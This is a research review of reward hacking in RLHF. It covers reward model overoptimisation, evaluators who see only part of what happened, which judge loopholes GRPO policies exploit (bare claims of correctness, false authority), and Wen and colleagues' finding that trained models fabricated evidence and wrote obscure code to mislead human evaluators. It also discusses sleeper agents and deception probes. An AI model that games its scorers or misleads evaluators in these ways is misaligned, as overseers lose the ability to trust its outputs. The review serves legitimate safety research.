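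Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge picks the right answer but gives a flawed critique. They counted a critique as flawed if it contained a false statement or focused on minor points and missed the main problem. To check this at scale, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with a human one. Critiques were flawed in 44.2% of right verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge called RM-R1, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since Gemini gave the right verdict on about 82% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, it gave both a right verdict and a sound critique on about 61%.

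In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and chooses the first for its better structure. The human critique says the second answer contains historical inaccuracies. The judge passes this item on a fixed test because it chose the first answer, but it would probably also have chosen a well-structured wrong answer over a plain right one.

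The rates are approximate, because a language model, Gemini, marked the critiques. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini's comparisons with human critiques were right between 80% and 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated similarity. Without a human critique for comparison, Gemini was right only 73% of the time. On maths problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, presumably because with so many possible answers, a lucky guess is unlikely.

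*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can detect reasoning that a language model wrote to justify an answer it already had. The researchers trained small language models on prompts that leaked the answer, for instance as the number of the maths question, until the models learned to rely on the leak. They then collected equal numbers of four kinds of response: right and wrong answers that didn't rely on a leak, right answers that relied on one, and wrong answers that followed a misleading one. Two Skywork reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking scored the responses, and the researchers accepted those above a cutoff they had chosen for accuracy.

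In mathematics, the share of accepted responses with right answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. In code, the gap was 7.15 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour responses built on a leaked answer because their reasoning often reads more fluently.

The numbers don't establish that. The difference between the two shares equals the share of accepted responses that were right because of a leak, minus the share that were wrong but faithful. Any scorer that rewards correct answers will tend to produce such a gap. A scorer that accepted every right answer and no wrong ones would have a gap of 50 points, since half of the right answers in the set relied on a leak. The result does imply that at least 9.4% of the accepted maths responses had right answers but reasoning that merely justified a leak, so the reward models didn't reliably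 reject such reasoning. Showing that fluency was the cause would require a test that varied fluency and kept everything else the same.

### Confident errors and honest uncertainty

A common criticism of RLHF is that it rewards confident errors over honest uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025), for example, states that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one with hedges, and that reward models learn to do the same. It cites a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues for the claim about raters and supports the claim about reward models by argument. Both claims are plausible, but *The Polite Liar* doesn't measure either.

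*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The human choices in the preference datasets were also biased against hedges, but not in favour of emphatic certainty. These averages don't measure how the model scores a correct hedged answer against a wrong confident one.

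*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to testing the claim. It proposes that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The experiment added an expression of uncertainty to the start of some answers. When both answers were wrong, every reward model tested scored the plain one significantly higher than the hedged one. When the right answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

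That supports a weaker version of the criticism. A reward model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly without hedges would rank roughly 60% correctly with them if its accuracy fell by the average amount. It would usually score a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one, but about a quarter less often than without the hedge.

Some penalty for hedging is reasonable if the reward model can't check the answer, because a hedge is some evidence that the answer is wrong. In this experiment, though, the researchers added the hedges, so the hedges weren't evidence of a wrong answer. The preference for a confident wrong answer over a hedged one is harder to defend, because the hedged answer at least warns the reader.

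*One Bias After Another* also describes an intervention on the reward models that significantly reduced the bias in every model tested. Afterwards, the models scored unhedged answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and lower where they had ranked them wrongly. This suggests that reward models contain some information about when their rankings are likely to be wrong, even though it has little effect on their ordinary scores.

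## Why does training find the scorer's mistakes?

Suppose a scorer rewards 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A policy that is right 20% of the time gives 1,000 answers. The scorer rewards 180 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the rewarded answers are right. On 1,000 harder questions, the policy is right only 2% of the time. With the same error rates, the scorer rewards 18 of the 20 right answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 16% of the rewarded answers are right.

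A false positive rate is also an average over many kinds of wrong answer, and training can shift the policy towards the kinds that the scorer accepts most often. Suppose again that the policy is right 20% of the time, but that 1% of its answers fall into a blind spot, a kind of wrong answer that the scorer always accepts. The scorer accepts about 9% of the other wrong answers, so its overall false positive rate is still 10%. Suppose also that after each round of training, the policy gives each kind of answer as often as it appeared among the previous round's accepted answers.

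| Rounds of training | Right answers | Blind-spot answers | Accepted by the scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 4% | 69% |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | 90% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 91% |
| 30 | 46% | 54% | 95% |
| 50 | 9% | 91% | 99% |

Accuracy climbs to 93% in three rounds because the scorer filters out most ordinary mistakes. But the scorer accepts every wrong answer in its blind spot and only 90% of the right answers, so the ratio of blind-spot answers to right ones grows by about 11% each round, and the blind-spot answers eventually replace the right ones. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no sign of trouble. This can happen without the policy searching for the blind spot, as long as it occasionally produces a blind-spot answer.

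### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Using human judges would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used a gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold judge's scores for the policy's answers. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a small model imitating a large one stands in for a large model imitating people.

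As the policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting score to 0. The gold score R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly overoptimisation reduces that improvement. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), so the gold score peaks there at R = α²/(4β). The score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL divergence.

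For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. The score R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

Best-of-n moves away from the original model very slowly as n grows, because its KL divergence from that model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would take about 5 million samples per question to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning does not slow down in this way. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

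Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. It can't hold at the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so the policy could gain more from them before the gold score began to fall. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because those trained on fewer barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. They tested only these two policy sizes, and today's policies are far larger.

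### Why the gold score falls

Some of the shortfall comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then raises quality by half as much as it raises the score, on average. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall.

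Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then keeps making its answers longer, well past the point where extra length helps. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also explain that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

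That suggests collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula implies if a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by βd ln k than after a single run of the same distance. At the distance where a single run would peak, its gold score is βd, so four stages would multiply the gain by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. They didn't test this prediction, which also assumes that the new labels are right, and they expect it to break down when the stages get very short.

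### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the general pattern is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

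In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They treat the quality of each of the policy's possible answers as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of N answers is then about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, so the most that can be gained from it is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K). Past the point where these two limits are equal, more optimisation can't be expected to improve quality and may reduce it, so the KL budget should grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

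They checked this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well. If the gain were proportional to that square root, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The experiment used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

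Later results on the KL penalty are mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. When the policy had moved the same distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training with a KL constraint to maximum entropy training, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, KL-constrained training stayed stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while maximum entropy training quickly overoptimised at rates above 10⁻⁷.

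Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but more likely than under an exponential distribution. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so this failure may not apply to them. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell with ordinary reward models, so training can go wrong even without enormous errors in the scorer.

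KL divergence is also a poor measure of overoptimisation. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, policies of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely at a similar KL divergence.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more striking case, in which GRPO trained a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL divergence was only 0.007, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. The two figures may not be comparable, because training software often reports an average per token, and the figure for a whole answer would be much larger. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training,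 and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In experiments with a gold judge, the training labels are right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, and that their experiments leave out this second source of overoptimisation. Lang and colleagues analysed one version of it, in which raters see only part of what the policy did but training treats them as if they had seen everything. Training then favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the raters, even with unlimited comparisons.

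If every answer is either right or wrong, the approval rate equals accuracy, plus the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. In the first section's example of 100 answers, approval was 60 + 16 − 6 = 70% before the extra training and 60 + 26 − 6 = 80% after it. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, the evaluator is accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones.

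Lang and colleagues prove a general version, in which behaviour can have any value. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimation minus the rater's average underestimation. If no single policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

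They call the first result deceptive inflation. The assistant that hid the error message from its failed installation is an example. The term means only that training favours behaviour that gives the rater false beliefs, and doesn't imply that the policy intends to deceive anyone.

The second result is overjustification, in which the policy performs worse in order to make its good work visible to the rater. Suppose installing a package quietly is worth 1 to the user, and installing it with a long log that the user would rather not read is worth 0.8. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and leaves the same empty log as a quiet installation. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 60% chance that the package was installed will value the result at 0.6. The long log scores higher, so training favours it, even though the quiet installation is worth more to the user.

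Letting the rater see everything would prevent both problems. If that is impossible, training could account for what the rater believes when they see each log. This works in the long-log example, because the ratings and the rater's beliefs together determine what each outcome is worth. It fails in the hidden-error example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so we can learn only an average value for the two cases from the ratings. A learned score that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors would fit the ratings just as well as the true score. A log that recorded the suppression would let raters judge the two cases separately.

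Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while RLHF with a correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings left the values undetermined there too. When the ratings and beliefs do determine the values, small errors in the model of the rater cause only small errors in the learned score. But they knew the simulated raters' beliefs exactly, and nobody has a comparable model of a real person reading a long log. They also mention mixing a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the policy about what it did.

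### Which mistake the policy finds first

A scorer usually makes several kinds of mistake, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. They studied 14 patterns of degenerate output that such judges can mark as correct, including stray punctuation, random characters, bare assertions that the answer is correct, and opening phrases with no reasoning after them.

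Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of the policy's answers that showed the pattern by the judge's false positive rate for it. They call the product exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in each training step gives how many times per step the judge should reward the pattern, on average.

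The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too few for any of them to become common within the 300 training steps. The researchers therefore taught the policy the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, with each pattern appearing in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages between runs, so that a pattern's frequency changed while the judge's false positive rate for it stayed the same.

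A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy, so they aren't 12 independent tests. The researchers also ran six new tests, each with only two planted patterns and a separate starting point, and recorded their predictions in advance. In one of these, the policy falsely claimed authority for its answer 2.2% of the time, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time, which gives 0.022 × 0.61 × 256, or about 3.4 rewards per step. The policy asserted that its answer was correct without showing any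 working in only 0.4% of answers, and the judge accepted 90% of those, for about 0.9 rewards per step. The policy exploited the false claim of authority first, at step 50, within the predicted range of 43 to 151. In all six tests, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

The false positive rate predicts whether a pattern will be exploited at all almost as well as exposure does, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.97. Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. One judge had an accuracy of 97.9%, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs because the model was less likely to accept the patterns that mattered.

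### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the degenerate patterns at the same rate, 14.7%, on both. The difference in exploitation comes from how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

GRPO reinforces an answer according to its advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's average. Take groups of eight with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

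√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, q is 1/8 and that answer gets an advantage of about 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.54. A degenerate answer that fools the judge on a hard problem may be the only one accepted in its group, in which case its advantage is more than four times what it would be alongside five right answers. The difference was smaller in the actual runs, where accepted answers on hard problems got about 2.6 times the advantage of those on easier problems, on average. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce that ratio to about two.

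Rejected answers have a negative advantage, so training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of answers on the hard problems and about 65% on the easy ones. A pattern that fools the judge 60% of the time would therefore become more common on hard problems and less common on easy ones. As in the example at the start of this section, the same false positive rate does more damage when right answers are scarce.

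This also explains why the first pattern exploited doesn't always last. In the test with the false claim of authority, the bare assertion of correctness began to spread rapidly 20 steps later and had replaced the false claim by the end of the run. Once most answers in a group show a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, a right answer or a pattern accepted 90% of the time has the advantage. By then the policy was giving few real answers, so the second pattern became dominant. Exposure at the start of training can't predict this change because it doesn't measure later competition.

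Blocking one pattern may also just lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, a different pattern took hold only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had.

The experiment used a single small policy and planted patterns, so it doesn't show how often such exploitation happens in ordinary training. Newer judges are also harder to fool with these patterns. A 27-billion-parameter judge from 2026 accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, though another with 35 billion parameters still accepted one of them 85% of the time.

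None of these outputs would persuade a person, either. Policies, however, already produce convincing wrong answers in large numbers without any planting. In Akimitsu's economics problems with the irrelevant passage, at least 35% of the answers were coherent but wrong. If GRPO works the same way on them, which Lyu and colleagues didn't test, it will reinforce a style of wrong answer whenever the scorer accepts that style more often than it accepts the policy's average attempt. This is most likely on hard questions, where the average attempt usually fails.

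## Does training on human feedback teach models to mislead their evaluators?

In at least one experiment, training on human feedback did teach models to mislead their evaluators. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, and people then accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, although the models had barely improved at their tasks. But a later re-examination found that in the question-answering part of the experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model had enough of the text to tell which answers were right. The experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so.

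Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers without its developer intending it. Earlier studies had mostly produced intended sophistry. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told a model to deceive people in order to get convincing arguments for misconceptions. Other researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that write flawed programs whenever a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Those experiments show that researchers can deliberately make a model mislead people. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a standard RLHF pipeline would also do this, and the dispute is largely about whether their pipeline was standard.

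### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right one and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

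The two policies, Meta's Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model for writing code, had 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first trained each policy to imitate examples, then used PPO to raise its score on one of three rewards.

For the questions, one reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. A more general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

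For programming, there wasn't enough human data to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 if it didn't. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, 0.63 with each other, and only 0.49 with true correctness.

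The evaluators were more capable than typical crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. They also hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

The evaluators had three minutes for each question, with the passage on the screen. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could only skim. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

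### What changed after training

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs, rule based on two tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

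Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 percentage points while approval rose by 9.4.

The rises in the false positive rate are also in percentage points, which has caused some confusion. Gizmodo, for example, reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer to a question. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, an increase of 24.1 percentage points, which makes approval of a wrong answer 59% more likely. For programs, the 18.3-point rise makes approval of a wrong program 62% more likely.

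Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate could have changed just because the policy was getting different questions wrong. QuALITY questions had only two options, so the policy picked the same wrong option both times and only its arguments differed. The comparison is less controlled for programs, because two wrong programs can fail different numbers of tests, and one that fails one test in 34 is harder to catch than one that fails them all.

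In each comparison, both versions were wrong on the same 100 or so of the 250 questions. If each of those questions had one independent verdict, the margin of error for the change in the false positive rate would be about plus or minus 13 points. The rises are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The starting rates for the questions also differ by almost 6 points, even though both come from the same untrained policy.

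With the general reward model, we can calculate from the other figures that the share of wrong but accepted answers rose by 9.3 points and the share of right but rejected answers fell by 1.9. The gap between approval and accuracy is the first share minus the second, and the error rate is their sum. The gap grew by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points and the error rate rose by 7.4, and only these two changes fit both figures.

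The task-specific reward model had a different effect. The evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, while their approval rate rose by only 6.0 points. If correctness stayed the same, wrong but accepted answers rose by 10.8 points and right but rejected answers by 4.8. The training seems to have made the arguments for both right and wrong answers harder to judge.

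Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the results. In question answering, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In programming, they rose for 90%. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on questions whether the answers came from the model before or after training. On programs from the trained model, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

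### How wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, many of the policy's arguments for wrong options had obvious flaws. Some defended one option at the start and the other at the end, and some cited made-up evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the policy still made up evidence, but its arguments were more consistent and the evidence seemed to fit them better.

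One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the policy wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The untrained version gave a general argument about publishers' costs. The trained version added what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for the economic benefits to Britain and the United States. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. The figures also concern national economies, not publishers' income, so a careful reader might have rejected the argument without checking them. In other cases, the policy picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which made the error harder to catch even for evaluators who looked them up.

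In programming, the untrained policy's incorrect programs usually failed an evaluator's first test. After training, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. But evaluators could easily find the error in the untrained policy's program because it had a separate, clearly written function for the main check. The trained policy's program put everything into nested loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on their tests instead.

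The trained policy's wrong programs typically had fewer helper functions and more branches. They also had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as code that could read past the end of a list. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that the reward favoured programs that worked on easy inputs, and evaluators mostly tested easy inputs.

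### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained policies by rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. They then had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. On QuALITY, evaluators often said they weren't sure, probably because the policy got no reward for improving its arguments. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

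This result is the best evidence that the rewards caused the original effect. If reinforcement learning made wrong answers more convincing regardless of the reward, the false positive rate should have risen about as much here. The result also suggests that the training software worked, since the policy improved when the reward favoured correct answers.

### The failed probe

A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, might catch wrong answers that people miss. Earlier researchers had built one for sleeper agents by comparing a model's activations on two short dialogues, one where an assistant says it is helpful and one where it says it isn't. That probe detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues adapted the method by training a small neural network on the activations and trying many settings. Their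 version also worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the policy they had trained themselves.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a method that detects intended sophistry may fail on unintended sophistry, so researchers should test detectors on both. The advice is sound, but the result doesn't show that the two kinds of sophistry are fundamentally different inside a model. A probe on a sleeper agent may only need to detect which of two modes the agent is in. A small policy that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign of the error for a probe to find.

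Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, warn that probes for deception can also detect things that often accompany it, such as role-play or high-stakes vocabulary. A probe's high score on sleeper agents might therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works in other cases. Still, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, already relies on Wen and colleagues' finding to interpret a possible null result in one of its experiments.

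### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the work but ended up re-examining it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They ran the original code for QuALITY with the general reward model and got a similar result, with the reward rising and correctness falling slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The published starting policy already answered B 88.5% of the time. This made them suspicious, so they checked the code.

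They found that during training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A policy that got all the answerable questions right and guessed the rest would be right only about 56–57% of the time. The policy therefore had very little room to become more accurate, though it could still improve its arguments.

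The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. A made-up quotation that fitted the argument could therefore score as well as a real one. Lang and colleagues analysed a similar situation, in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

A table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs and leaves out the passage, so Chandna and colleagues aren't quite right that the paper never mentions these features of the setup. But Wen and colleagues don't explain the omission or discuss how it might affect the results, and a reader could easily miss it.

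Chandna and colleagues found milder versions of the problem in programming. The software cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged denser code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect in programming, but they didn't repeat the programming training.

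### Training with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY experiment with the full story available to both the policy and the general reward model. The stories are too long for Llama 2, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original experiment asked for the answer first. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's prompt to ask for a judgement of correctness and to explain which quotations matched the story word for word.

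As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training. Correctness also rose, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had originally fallen from about 52% to 50%.

This shows that the original result doesn't hold for every RLHF setup on this task, but several things changed at once, so it's unclear which change was responsible. The marked quotations, for example, would make fabricated evidence much easier to penalise, even for a reward model with weak comprehension of the story.

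Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effects. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a change to see what it contributed. They shortened the stories again and stopped showing them to the reward model, but kept the new policy and prompts. Correctness stayed close to 50%, so the missing text seems to explain most of the gap between 50% and 72%.

But correctness didn't fall in the ablation, even though the missing text was again a problem, so the missing text can't fully explain the fall in the original experiment. Either the new policy or the new prompts also mattered, or the small fall was partly chance. Chandna and colleagues didn't test the policy and the prompts separately. They claim at one point that the original reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, but their ablation contradicts this.

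The ablation is also weaker evidence about unintended sophistry than it may seem. Chandna and colleagues found no reward hacking, which they define as a rise in reward together with a fall in correctness. But the original fall in correctness was only about 2 points, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers while correctness failed to improve. A policy that stays at 50% and gets better at arguing would fit that finding. No one had people judge the answers from the ablation, so we don't know whether they became more convincing.

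### Intent and realism

The version of the critique posted in December 2025 includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they never told the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that imperfect rewards are common and that researchers who use one don't necessarily intend everything it leads to. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a system built with a particular problem so that researchers can study it, and say they intended the flaws in the rewards but not the deception of human evaluators.

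This is a fair defence of their intentions, but it fits awkwardly with the paper, which defines intended sophistry partly by its use of non-standard engineering practices and puts a study that used deliberately exploitable rewards in that category. If the researchers left out the story on purpose to create a flawed reward, their experiment looks more like that study. If they left it out by accident, the sophistry was certainly unintended, but the pipeline was faulty. Either way, "standard" is a poor description of the pipeline.

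The reply makes two arguments that the setup is realistic. First, popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and developers without a large AI company's budget may have to do the same. Second, a reward model that isn't shown the story simulates a real judge who has no time to check a long article, much as earlier debate experiments limited what judges could read.

Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier work had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some cases, a second debater arguing the other side. The argument about time also doesn't fit the task-specific reward model very well, because that model learned from people who had no time limit and whom earlier researchers had told to do their best.

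Still, reward models often can't check the answers they score. For a factual question put to a chatbot, the reward model is normally given only the question and the answer, and it may not have learned the facts. In this respect, Wen and colleagues' reward model is more like those in ordinary use than one would think from the critique.

Withholding the story from the policy is harder to defend. The judges' lack of time doesn't justify it, since the policy is the one that has to answer the question. In ordinary training, a policy can often raise its score by answering correctly. Here it mostly couldn't, so persuasion was almost the only way to improve. If a model trained to answer questions about documents always gave the same letter, its developer would probably look for a bug.

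### What survives the critique

The finding that the 35 readers and 10 programmers accepted more wrong answers after training still stands, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study and don't dispute its result. The readers could also see the passage, while the reward model couldn't, so the policy learned arguments that worked on people who had more information than the reward model. That supports Wen and colleagues' argument that a policy trained to exploit a scorer can also exploit people, even without their feedback during training.

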